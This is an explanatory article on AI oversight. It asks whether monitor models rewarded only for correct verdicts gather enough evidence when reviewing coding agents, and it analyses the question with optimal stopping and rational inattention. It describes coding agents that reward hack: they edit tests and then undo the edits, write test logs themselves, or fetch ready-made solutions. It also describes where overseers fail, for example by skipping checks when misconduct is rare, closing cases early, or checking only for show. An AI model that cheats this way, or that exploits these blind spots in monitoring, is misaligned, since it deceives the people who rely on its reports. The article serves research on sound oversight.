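# Will AI overseers rewarded only for their verdicts investigate enough?

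## What the overseer is rewarded for

An AI overseer is an AI model that reviews the work or conduct of another AI system and can use tools to gather evidence before it gives a verdict, which in the simplest case is "flag" or "clear". The principal is the person or organisation that trains the overseer and bears the losses from wrong verdicts. The usual way to train a model on a task with a checkable answer is to reward correct answers, and the same method works for verdicts. But a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct verdict reached through careful investigation. Whether overseers trained this way will investigate enough is a question about incentives, and similar questions arise in statistics and economics.

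### From passive judges to judges that gather evidence

Language models have graded other models' output for some years, mostly from a fixed packet of text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this older design as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where the judge $J$ maps the thing under review, $x$, and some supplied context, $C$, to a verdict $\hat{y}$. Such a judge cannot open a file or run a test. That is often good enough for a chat answer, but often not for the work of a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision), because the decisive facts are in files, databases and test runs that the packet may leave out. The judge in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) receives the problem statement and the final code but not the history of tool calls, so it cannot see whether the agent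 tampered with the test file along the way.

Developers have responded by giving judges tools. The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) retrieves saved records of a computer-using agent, inspects the agent's workspace, and looks for more evidence if the outcome is still unclear. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests these skills. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave a code-reviewing model access to the whole repository and let it execute code (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than a reviewer that saw only the proposed change. But on benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two fixed responses, You and colleagues found no general advantage for judges with tools or multi-step checking, though such benchmarks barely test the search for missing evidence.

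Volume is the other reason to build AI overseers. By October 2025 the OpenAI reviewer handled more than 100,000 external code submissions a day. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how frontier companies have monitor models read the transcripts of their internal agents and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a human had to adjudicate every flag. Anthropic's researchers had already built investigator agents for alignment audits because, according to their *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), human audits take time and are hard to validate.

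### One review from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and forbids it to edit the tests. Hours later, the agent reports that the bug is gone and all tests pass. The overseer receives the task, the agent's report, the final code changes, the command log, the test logs and a copy of the workspace.

Before the overseer looks at anything, its best estimate of the probability of misconduct is the base rate, the share of reviewed cases in which misconduct is present. It then chooses a check, which is one evidence-gathering step such as a search, a file read or a test run. Suppose the final changes look clean, so the overseer reads the workspace history for edits to test files that the agent later undid. In *Truthgate* (2026), an experiment with coding agents on impossible tasks, no cheating agent's final changes included an edited test, but at least one cheating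 agent had edited a test during the run and then undone the edit. If the history shows nothing, the overseer next examines whether a test run produced the test log or the agent wrote the file itself. After that, it could run the tests. Each result changes the posterior, the probability of misconduct given the evidence so far, until the overseer stops and gives its verdict. Investigative effort means the number of checks it made before stopping, the resources they used and how informative they were.

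The overseer can look for many kinds of shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several used by coding agents, including fetching a ready-made solution, altering the test machinery, and changing whatever determines correctness, such as which tests are skipped or what outputs are expected.

You et al. write the same loop in symbols. At step $t$ the judge holds a state $s_t$, picks a check $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, receives a result $o_t$, and updates the state to $s_{t+1}$. At the stopping time $T$ it turns the final state into a verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$. The judge's effort is determined by $\pi$, which selects the checks, and $T$, which sets when they end. Designers may fix $T$ in advance or leave it to the policy.

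*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, includes a working overseer close to this sketch. An auditor model with file and shell access reads each finished run, starting with the submitted program, the scores and the execution logs. It then rules the run CLEAN, SUSPICIOUS or CHEATING, citing evidence by file and line. To test the auditor, Lu and colleagues pushed the agents towards cheating by withholding a credential they needed. The auditor agreed with a human annotator on all eight runs, but seven contained clear violations, so an auditor that ruled CHEATING on every run without opening a file would have agreed on seven. The test therefore provides little evidence of how hard an overseer looks when misconduct is rare.

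### Paying for the verdict, or for the steps

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final verdict or answer, and is 1 if that is correct and 0 if not. A process reward depends on the steps the model takes to reach the verdict.

The most common algorithm in this literature is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each case the model produces a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

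$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an overseer attempts one review eight times and reaches the right verdict in six. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. In one of the six, the overseer may have found the undone edit in the workspace history, and in another it may have flagged on a hunch. Every step of both attempts gets the same +0.58. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO with an outcome reward has no explicit mechanism for crediting single steps. If a careful investigation ends in a wrong verdict, training makes all its good checks less likely.

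An outcome reward can still teach an overseer to check. Over many cases, attempts that include a useful check reach the right verdict more often, so training makes that check more likely. But the reward reinforces a check only as much as the check improves accuracy, so it does little to encourage one that rarely changes whether the verdict is right, however much the principal wants it made.

Process rewards give credit for individual steps. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a second model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores from that point on. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) keeps the outcome advantage and adds a weighted process advantage, so that useful and redundant actions in the same attempt get different signals. Accuracy alone may not show the effect of a process reward. In one comparison in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent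 Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), adding a process reward raised diagnostic accuracy only from 0.777 to 0.782, while the scores for evidence-gathering rose sharply.

Somebody still has to score the steps, and a scorer that knows the answer can reward lucky guesses, as an outcome reward does. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four cups, one of which hides a red cylinder. After the agent has lifted two cups, the cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. An outcome reward gives the answer "cup 4" a 1 or a 0 depending on luck, and a judge that can see the cylinder may also reward the lucky guess. The paper's process reward uses the exact posterior, so it scores the answer at about −7.4 wherever the cylinder is, and lifting another cup at roughly zero. This works because a simulator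 can compute the posterior, which nobody can do for a real coding agent's logs.

### What counts as enough

More checking is not always better, since checks take time and computing power and delay whatever waits on the verdict. "Enough" here means the effort that the principal would choose given its own losses and costs. If $L_m$ is the loss from missed misconduct, $L_f$ the loss from a false flag, $c$ the cost of a check and $n$ the number of checks, the principal wants to minimise

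$$L_m \, P(\text{miss}) + L_f \, P(\text{false flag}) + c \, \mathbb{E}[n].$$

An overseer under a plain outcome reward maximises the probability of a right verdict, minus whatever penalty training places on effort. This differs from the principal's objective in two ways. The reward treats a miss and a false flag as equally bad, though the principal may lose fifty times as much from the miss. The penalty for a check during training may also be unrelated to $c$.

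Trębacz and colleagues make this sort of calculation for reported bugs. They value a report at the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of human verification, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. Developers bypass a noisy reviewer, so Trębacz and colleagues accept that the deployed one will miss somewhat more bugs. For the automatic checks used while training code-writing models, they want a checker that is too sensitive. The same evidence may therefore justify a flag in training but not in deployment. They also found diminishing returns from more computing. On a set of known serious bugs, the reviewer caught a large share with a small fraction of the computing budget spent on writing the code, and more budget mainly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. The set contained only bugs that people had already found, so the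 result is limited evidence about what longer searches would find.

An overseer can fail to meet that standard in three ways. It can make *too few checks*, investigating less than the principal would choose. This can happen even when every verdict is reasonable, because if misconduct is rare, a verdict of "clear" is probably right before any check.

*Premature closure* is giving a verdict before the evidence supports it. An overseer can run many checks and still do this. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) describes a small aircraft that failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found one weak engine cylinder, but nobody oversaw the test and the maintenance records were missing, and the official investigation left the cause undetermined. An untrained model declared that engine failure was established and closed the case. A premature verdict can still turn out to be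 right, and an outcome reward then reinforces it.

*Searching for show* means making checks that do not influence the verdict, so that the record looks thorough. It is the hardest to spot from the log, which is what a human supervisor would read. It can be detected by measuring evidence dependence, which is how much the verdict changes when the evidence it should rest on is removed or altered. Bi and colleagues delete the items that a conclusion rests on, delete the same number of other items in a control version, and compare how often the model still closes the case. An outcome reward alone neither encourages nor discourages searching for show, but a badly chosen process reward does encourage it. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) notes that a reward for covering a reference list of tool calls encourages extra calls, since each one is another chance of a match.

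The opposite error is over-search, which means making unnecessary checks or continuing to check after the evidence is sufficient. *LightSearcher* (2025) describes this in search agents whose training prioritizes accuracy, which retrieve increasingly often to be safe. If the overseer lost nothing by extra effort, over-search would be the error to expect.

### Where a cost of effort comes from

A model does not get tired or bored, so it will check too little only if, during training, extra checks lower its expected reward or something keeps it from trying them.

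The most obvious pressure to investigate less comes from explicit penalties on tool calls. *Synthesize and Reward* subtracts $\alpha \max(0, n - B)/B$ from the reward, where $n$ is the number of tool calls, $B$ is the budget, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) covers other methods of this kind, which aim to cut redundant calls without losing accuracy. *LightSearcher* sets its baseline at the fewest calls used in any earlier attempt that answered the same question well. That is reasonable for open questions but would be risky for a two-way verdict, because one lucky guess with no checks would set the baseline at zero.

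Even a small penalty for each check can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy case reach the right verdict, four with one check and four with three, and each check reduces the reward by 0.01. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.97, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are +1 and −1. This pushes the model towards fewer checks more strongly than the +0.58 advantage in the earlier example pushed it towards a right verdict. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages, while no penalty would make them all zero. Some versions of GRPO, such as the one in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leave out the division, so the advantages here would be only +0.01 and −0.01.

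Limits on turns or tool calls are common even where there is no penalty. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), agents trained on final answers typically work under a hard cap on tool calls. A cap acts as a penalty when an attempt that reaches it without a verdict is scored as a failure. Bi and colleagues allow 15 turns, score a missing verdict like a wrong one, and penalise turns beyond six. Each turn can request at most 12 items, so the six unpenalised turns cover at most 72, while the median case file has 115. In the experiments of Sin and colleagues, an episode without an answer earns nothing, so near the limit any guess is better than another check. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) avoids this penalty by using a separate step that, when the budget runs out, gives a verdict on the evidence collected so far.

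A time discount has a similar effect but is more gradual. Sin and colleagues multiply the reward for a right answer at step $t$ by $e^{-\lambda t/T}$, where $T$ is here the step limit and $\lambda$ the strength of the discount. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, for example, a right answer at the limit earns about 90% of the reward for an immediate one. A check then increases the expected reward only if it improves the chance of being right by enough to outweigh the discount for the delay.

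The results of an investigation can also mislead the overseer. You et al. warn that retrieval may return weak evidence and that a judge may misread what a tool returns. When nothing is wrong, a harmless oddity in a log can lead the overseer to change a correct "clear" to a false flag. If that happens often enough, training on verdicts will discourage investigation, and the verdicts will be more accurate as a result. An overseer that was better at reading logs would be misled less often by the same check.

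The last source is habit. The untrained models that Sin and colleagues tested gave 64 to 97% of their answers on one benchmark before the evidence was sufficient, despite instructions to wait. Habits matter because GRPO compares only the attempts a model makes, so if none of the eight contains the decisive check, training can't reinforce it. A model can also start with a high rate of tool use. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model trained to use image tools began at about 0.63 calls per sample, possibly because of its preparatory training, and fell to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 steps. *Learning When Not to Act* warns that a strong penalty early in training stops the model from trying tools before it has learned when they help.

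### A running case

A simple numerical example will help compare the theories. Misconduct is present in 5% of reviews, so 1,000 reviews include 50 with misconduct and 950 without. The overseer has one kind of check, which gives a warning in 80% of the reviews with misconduct and a false alarm in 10% of the clean ones.

The numbers are illustrative, but the low base rate is realistic for routine work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reviewing agent denied 7 of 720 actions, about 1%, in a deployment snapshot at OpenAI. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for defects of various kinds. Neither figure measures the rate of misconduct, which depends on the agents and on what the principal forbids. If the rate is 5%, an overseer that clears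 every case without reading it is right 95% of the time.

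## Optimal stopping and the value of one more check

In the running case, an overseer may or may not earn more by checking before the verdict than by clearing every review without reading it. The theory of optimal stopping deals with this choice of how long to keep using resources to search for evidence before acting on the results.

### Wald's sequential test

The theory grew out of a problem from the Second World War. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis came across it as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group, and the statistician Abraham Wald solved it, according to QuantEcon's lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*. A conventional test fixes the number of observations in advance, but Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) let the number depend on what the observations showed.

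For an overseer, the two hypotheses are "misconduct" and "clean". Each check gives a result $o_i$ that is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. The likelihood ratio after $n$ checks is

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(o_i \mid \text{misconduct})}{P(o_i \mid \text{clean})}.$$

If $p_0$ is the base rate and $p_n$ the posterior after $n$ checks, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\Lambda_n.$$

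In the running example, a warning multiplies the odds of misconduct by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22.

In Wald's test, the overseer flags when the ratio $\Lambda_n$ reaches an upper threshold, $\Lambda_{\text{flag}}$, clears when it falls to a lower one, $\Lambda_{\text{clear}}$, and otherwise makes another check. The thresholds also limit the test's errors. If $\alpha$ is the share of clean reviews it flags and $\beta$ the share of misconduct it clears, then $\alpha \le (1-\beta)/\Lambda_{\text{flag}}$ and $\beta \le \Lambda_{\text{clear}}(1-\alpha)$. With an upper threshold of 19, for example, the test flags at most one clean review in 19.

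Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs no more observations on average than any other test with error rates at least as low, whichever hypothesis is true. Their theorem doesn't determine which error rates justify the observations they require. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, assigned losses to wrong decisions and to observations. They gave explicit solutions for two actions and a constant loss per observation, which is the simplest form of the overseer's problem.

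### Where the thresholds come from

Let $J(p)$ be the lowest expected total loss, from errors and checks together, that an overseer with posterior $p$ can achieve. With the losses $L_m$ and $L_f$ and the cost per check $c$ as before, the Bellman equation is

$$J(p) = \min\{\, p\,L_m,\;\; (1-p)\,L_f,\;\; c + \mathbb{E}[J(p')] \,\}.$$

The first term is the expected loss from clearing now, and the second is the expected loss from flagging now. The third is the cost of one more check plus the expected loss from acting optimally afterwards, where $p'$ is the posterior after the new result. The equation is recursive because the value of a check depends on what the overseer does next, including whether it checks again.

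If the overseer is already certain, it loses nothing by stopping and loses $c$ by checking again. So its best policy is to clear below some posterior $p_{\text{clear}}$, flag above some posterior $p_{\text{flag}}$, and keep checking in between. These are Wald's thresholds in another form. They don't depend on how many checks the overseer has made, so twenty fruitless checks are no reason to settle for weaker evidence on the twenty-first.

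A cap on tool calls makes an overseer's best choice depend on how many calls remain, as in the Bellman equation that Tuisov (2026) writes for a fixed budget in *Search as Computation Allocation*. With one check left, the overseer should make it only if the result could change the verdict. The cap does not bias the verdict itself, though, because the best final decision depends on the evidence in hand and not on the rule that ended the search (Parmigiani, 2012, *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*).

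QuantEcon solves an example with a loss of 25 for either error and a cost of 1.25 per observation. The thresholds are 0.256 and 0.794, and a decision from even odds takes 3.34 observations on average. When the cost doubles to 2.5, the thresholds move closer together and the average falls to 1.49. Above a cost of about 4.24, the decision-maker decides without making any observations, whatever the starting belief.

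The thresholds also depend on the losses. Doubling the loss from a miss, with the cost back at 1.25, lowers $p_{\text{clear}}$ from 0.256 to 0.116, because clearing now takes stronger evidence of innocence. The miss rate falls from 9.5% to 3.5%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 17.6% to 21.4%. The search also becomes longer on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A principal who loses more from a miss therefore wants more flags and more checking.

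### One check under an accuracy reward

The value of information is the expected gain in reward from making a check before deciding. Tuisov credits the idea to Howard's work of 1966. For a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a single check followed by a verdict is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(p', 1-p')] - \max(p, 1-p),$$

which is the expected rise in the overseer's confidence in its best verdict.

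In the running case, the first check gives a warning in 135 of every thousand reviews, 40 with misconduct and 95 without. A warning raises the probability of misconduct from 5% to 40/135, or about 30%, and a clean result lowers it to about 1.2%, so "clear" is the better verdict either way. The expected confidence in that verdict after the check is 0.135 × 0.704 + 0.865 × 0.988 = 0.95, the same as before. The check therefore has no value, even if it uses no resources.

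Yet the check removes nearly a third of the uncertainty about whether misconduct occurred (0.09 of 0.29 bits of entropy). If the overseer had to state a probability and earned a logarithmic score for it, the check would be worth exactly those 0.09 bits, by a theorem that Tuisov proves. When only the verdict is rewarded, information has value only if it changes the verdict. The odds of misconduct start at 1 to 19, so the evidence must multiply them by more than 19 before "flag" becomes the better verdict. One warning multiplies them by 8, which is not enough.

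Radner and Stiglitz described this flat start in 1984. Whitmeyer (2024) explains it in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When only a few actions are available, each is best over a range of beliefs, and evidence that leaves the belief inside that range has no value. Under an accuracy reward, "clear" is the best verdict when the probability of misconduct is between 0 and 50%. A single check of the kind in the running case is worth something only if the probability of misconduct before the check is between about 11% and 82%.

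The flat start depends on the kind of check as well as on the reward. Suppose a different check exposed one cheat in a hundred and never raised a false alarm. It would almost always find nothing, but a positive result would prove cheating, so the check would be worth 0.0005 from the start. Whitmeyer shows that if the decision-maker can choose freely what to learn, even a very small amount of information has positive value.

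### Planning for the second check

An overseer that plans ahead makes one check and clears if the result is clean. If the result is a warning, it makes a second, independent check and flags only if that also gives a warning. Two warnings multiply the odds of misconduct by 64, raising its probability to 77%.

Per thousand reviews, both checks give warnings in 32 with misconduct and 9.5 without. Flagging these reviews corrects 32 verdicts and makes 9.5 wrong, for a net gain of 22.5 right verdicts. Accuracy therefore rises by 2.25 percentage points to 97.25%. The plan uses an average of 1.135 checks per review, because only the 13.5% of reviews with a first warning need the second. It is worthwhile if each check uses resources worth less than 0.0225/1.135, or about 0.02, of the reward for a right verdict.

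Longer plans can be worthwhile at slightly higher costs per check. After two warnings, a third check is worth about 0.05, because 23% of flags raised at that point would be wrong. An overseer that follows a first warning with up to three more checks, and flags after three warnings in total, reaches 98.3% accuracy and breaks even at a cost of just over 0.025 per check. No plan yields a net gain at a cost of 0.05 or more, because even perfect knowledge would raise accuracy by only 5 points, and the first check alone would cancel that gain.

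An overseer that asks only whether the next check would change its verdict never starts any of these plans. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) analyses this one-step rule for programs that must decide how long to deliberate, and finds that it tends to stop too early, since changing one's mind often takes more than one result. The paper also proves that the rule never makes a check where the optimal policy would stop. The one-step rule is right to stop if it would also stop in every situation that further checks could lead to. This condition fails in the running case, because a check at 5% is worth nothing on its own, but after a first warning, at 30%, the next one is worth 0.167. The first check therefore has value because it shows when the second is worth making.

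*MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2012) describes the same problem in game-playing programs that choose a move by simulating many continuations. Often no result from a single simulation could change which move looks best, so the simulation's one-step value is zero, even though many simulations together are worth the computation.

Spreading checks thinly can therefore be worse than concentrating them. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (2010) finds that when dividing a measurement budget among many identical options, it is often better to ignore some of them completely. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 checks for 1,000 reviews and must allocate them in advance. One check per review yields no extra correct verdicts, while two checks on each of 500 reviews yield about 11.

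A second reason to look ahead in real investigations is that some steps produce no evidence and only make other steps possible, such as listing the files in a workspace or finding the test logs. An overseer that looks only one step ahead would never take these steps because, as Tuisov notes, such a step can have zero value on its own and substantial value as part of a sequence.

Hay and colleagues also show that the expected number of checks in an optimal search is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a check. Under the accuracy reward, the value of perfect information is 0.05, so if each check costs 0.01, an optimal overseer makes at most five checks per review on average. There can be no upper limit on the number in a single review, because warnings and clean results may keep cancelling out. A hard cap on checks therefore cuts short the reviews in which the evidence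 is most evenly balanced.

### When a miss costs as much as ten false alarms

Suppose the principal loses 1 from a false flag and 10 from a miss. Flagging is then better when the probability of misconduct, $p$, satisfies $10p > 1-p$, or $p > 1/11$ (about 9%). The evidence now has to multiply the prior odds by only 1.9 instead of 19, so a single warning is more than enough.

Without a check, the principal's best choice is to clear, with an expected loss of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 false alarms per review. If the overseer makes one check and flags on a warning, the expected loss is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 from misses plus 0.095 from false flags, or 0.195 in total. One check therefore reduces the principal's expected loss by 0.305, but it is worth nothing under the accuracy reward.

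The next table compares five rules over 1,000 reviews. The loss column counts a miss as ten false alarms and adds nothing for the checks themselves.

| Rule | Misconduct caught (of 50) | False flags | Right verdicts | Principal's loss | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 0 | 0 | 950 | 500 | 0 |
| Check once, flag on a warning | 40 | 95 | 895 | 195 | 1,000 |
| Check again after a warning, flag on two | 32 | 9.5 | 972.5 | 189.5 | 1,135 |
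| After a first warning, up to four checks in all, flag on three warnings | 35.8 | 2.7 | 983.2 | 144.3 | 1,300 |
| Best of three checks on every review | 44.8 | 26.6 | 968.2 | 78.6 | 2,187 |

The second rule cuts the principal's loss by 61% but lowers accuracy from 95% to 89.5%, so training on accuracy would discourage an overseer from using it. The last rule, which stops early if the first two checks agree, gives 15 fewer correct verdicts than the one above it but almost halves the principal's loss, mainly because it catches nine more cases of misconduct. It catches them by checking again after a clean first result, which the accuracy reward discourages at this base rate.

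At a cost of 0.05 per check, the two objectives lead to the most different choices possible. The overseer rewarded for accuracy makes no checks. The principal would choose the last rule in the table, which averages about 2.2 checks per review and would reduce the principal's total loss from 500 to 188.

The gap comes from the equal error weights in the overseer's reward, so it can arise even if the overseer has no defect and doesn't dislike work. Replacing those weights with the principal's would remove this part of the gap. Unlimited independent checks that used no resources would also remove it, because they would eventually move every posterior close to 0 or 1, where the same verdict is best under both objectives. The error weights matter when checks use substantial resources or run out, or when each one adds little information.

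### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the overseer knows how reliable its checks are, but the overseer may overestimate or underestimate their reliability. If it believes the false-alarm rate is 30% when the true rate is 10%, it thinks each warning multiplies the odds of misconduct by only 2.7. Two warnings then raise its estimate of misconduct only to 27%, so it sees no benefit in the two-check plan. If it instead believes the rate is 1%, it thinks a single warning means misconduct with 81% probability. Its excessive trust in the tool leads to premature closure: it flags after one warning, and 95 of its 135 flags are false. Training on verdicts should correct such beliefs over time, because false flags lose reward, but only for the tools and agents that appear in training.

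Independence is the most fragile assumption. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* states Wald's result for independent observations and two simple hypotheses. An overseer that searches the same log twice with slightly different words gets the same harmless oddity twice. Suppose that the second check repeats the first result with probability $r$ and is independent otherwise. The gain from the two-check plan is then $0.0225 - 0.0775r$, so a moderate overlap of $r \approx 0.29$ eliminates it.

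An overseer that recognises that its checks overlap will either look for a different kind of evidence or stop, while one that treats them as independent will check too much and become too confident. Tuisov's version of the Bellman equation does not require independence, because it uses the whole record of past results instead of a single posterior. But nobody can calculate the best policy for a realistic record, and the simple rule with two fixed thresholds no longer holds.

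An overseer with the wrong prior misjudges when to check and when to flag. Developers often balance their training sets, and at a base rate of 50% a single check is worth 0.35 under the accuracy reward, so an overseer trained this way checks readily. If it carries the same prior into routine work, where the rate is 5%, it checks too much. After one clean result, it still puts the probability of misconduct at 18% and values another check at 0.064. The correct probability is 1.2%, at which another check followed by a verdict has no value. In the running case, 865 of 1,000 reviews begin with a clean result. The overseer would also flag on a single warning, which would produce the 95 false flags.

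Training at a base rate below 5% has the opposite effect. At 1%, the probability of misconduct is only 39% even after two warnings, so the overseer needs three before a flag is worthwhile. A plan that stops at the first clean result and flags after three warnings is worthwhile only if each check costs less than about 0.004. So as misconduct becomes rarer, the overseer has to plan further ahead for a smaller gain.

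The average rate can also hide differences between reviews. Suppose one review in ten looks suspicious at first sight and has a 41% chance of misconduct, while the others have a 1% chance. The average is still 5%. An overseer with an accuracy reward would make a first check in the suspicious reviews, where it is worth 0.27, and would clear the rest without checking them unless checks took very little effort. It would investigate more than in the uniform case, but it would not investigate misconduct that looks ordinary.

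Wald's problem also assumes that the fact being checked doesn't change. That suits the review of a finished run, but an overseer that watches one agent for months faces a state that may change. Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, studies a decision-maker who pays a fixed cost for each update about a state that switches at random. Between updates, the belief drifts back to the long-run average. Under the best policy, the decision-maker eventually either stops learning or updates at regular intervals. Barilla also finds "learning traps", in which someone who starts out poorly informed never begins to check, but would have kept checking forever with better initial information. A thorough first briefing from the principal could therefore determine whether the overseer ever investigates.

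Language models are least likely to satisfy the last assumption, that the learner is optimal. Tuisov proves that a check never has negative value before its cost, but the proof assumes a decision-maker who reads results correctly and ignores useless ones. If a model misreads logs, even a free check can do harm. Models also don't reliably act on what they believe. Sin and colleagues had untrained models write down which answers were still possible before each action. On 3 to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model's own list still held several answers, the model committed to one anyway. Committing early in this way leads to less checking than the theory predicts.

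Reinforcement learning may not find the optimal plan either. The two-check plan needs three habits: making a first check, checking again after a warning, and flagging after a second warning. The first habit is useless without the other two. An overseer that flags after one warning is wrong 70% of the time, so it learns to clear instead, and its first check then no longer affects any verdict. Even a small penalty on tool calls will now eliminate that check. The overseer then stops making the attempts from which it could learn the full plan, and even the full plan changes the verdict in only about 4% of reviews. A learner that improves by small local steps can therefore end up making no checks, like the one-step rule, even when the penalty is low enough that a far-sighted overseer would investigate.

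If training doesn't penalize the overseer for making checks, the prediction reverses. An optimal overseer would keep checking as long as some sequence of results could still change its verdict, well past the point where the principal, who pays for the computing, would want it to stop. An imperfect learner gets the same reward with or without the checks that don't change its verdict, so the number it makes will depend largely on the habits it had before training.

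## Rational inattention and rare misconduct

In the running case, the overseer had one kind of check, with fixed reliability, and could only decide how often to use it. A real overseer also decides what to look for. The economist Christopher Sims included that choice in his theory of rational inattention (1998, 2003). In his theory, the decision-maker can obtain any evidence it likes, but doing so lowers its payoff in proportion to the uncertainty that the evidence removes. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what this implies for a choice among a few actions, such as "flag" and "clear".

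### A price on information

The theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the probability of misconduct is $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The entropy of the overseer's belief is zero when the overseer is certain and highest at even odds, where it is 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At a 5% base rate of misconduct, it is 0.20 nats. The mutual information between a signal and the truth is the average fall in entropy from seeing the signal.

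The decision-maker first chooses a signal, which can be any rule that makes some results more likely in one state than in another. This reduces its reward by $\lambda$ for each nat of mutual information between the signal and the state. It then sees the result and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Matějka and McKay motivate the reduction by supposing that the decision-maker asks a series of yes-or-no questions for a fixed fee each, since the reduction is proportional to the expected number of questions.

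They prove that the best strategy follows a logit rule. If action $i$ pays $v_i$ in the true state, the decision-maker takes it with probability

$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}},$$

where $P_i^0$ is the share of all cases in which it takes action $i$. When $\lambda$ is tiny, the decision-maker nearly always takes the best action. When $\lambda$ is large, the exponentials are all close to 1, so the truth hardly affects the choice. The prior enters through the weights $P_i^0$, which are part of the optimal plan. An action that looks poor in advance gets a low weight. If the weight is zero, the decision-maker never takes the action, even in the cases where it would be right.

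### When the overseer does not look

Suppose the overseer earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Let $q$ be the share of reviews that it flags. Matějka and McKay's result reduces the whole problem to choosing the $q$ that maximises

$$\lambda\left[\,p \ln\!\left(q e^{1/\lambda} + 1 - q\right) + (1-p)\ln\!\left(q + (1-q)e^{1/\lambda}\right)\right].$$

This expression is concave in $q$, so the overseer should never flag if a small increase from $q = 0$ doesn't help. The slope at zero is positive only if $p > (1-p)e^{-1/\lambda}$, which is the same as

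$$p > \frac{1}{1+e^{1/\lambda}}.$$

The overseer acquires no information and clears every case when $p$ is at or below this threshold. By symmetry, it flags every case without reading any when $p$ is at or above $1 - 1/(1+e^{1/\lambda})$. It investigates when $p$ is between the two thresholds.

At a base rate of 5%, the odds against misconduct are 19 to 1, so the overseer investigates only if $\lambda$ is below $1/\ln 19$, or about 0.34. Becoming certain about the case would raise the overseer's expected reward by 0.05 and require 0.20 nats of information, so it would be better than ignoring the case only if $\lambda$ is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.34, only partial evidence is worth gathering.

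As misconduct becomes rarer, the highest $\lambda$ at which the overseer looks falls slowly, to 0.22 at a base rate of 1% and 0.14 at 0.1%. At a base rate of 50% there is no such limit. The overseer can choose a signal as weak as it likes, so at even odds it always buys at least a little information. (The calculation takes the base rate as fixed, though agents may cheat more where they expect nobody to look.)

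### When a miss counts ten times as much

With a loss of $L_m$ for a miss and $L_f$ for a false flag, the overseer clears everything unread if

$$p \le \frac{1-e^{-L_f/\lambda}}{e^{L_m/\lambda}-e^{-L_f/\lambda}},$$

and flags everything unread if

$$p \ge \frac{e^{L_f/\lambda}-1}{e^{L_f/\lambda}-e^{-L_m/\lambda}}.$$

Setting both losses to 1 gives back the thresholds for the accuracy reward.

When $\lambda = 1$, an overseer rewarded for accuracy ignores every case in which the probability of misconduct is below 27%, so it never investigates at 5%. If the penalty is 10 for a miss and 1 for a false flag, this lower threshold falls to 0.003%, and the overseer does investigate at 5%. At that probability, the effort of finding out the truth would subtract at most 0.20 from the overseer's payoff under either reward. Knowing the truth would prevent an expected loss of 0.05 under the accuracy reward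 and 0.5 when misses count ten times as much.

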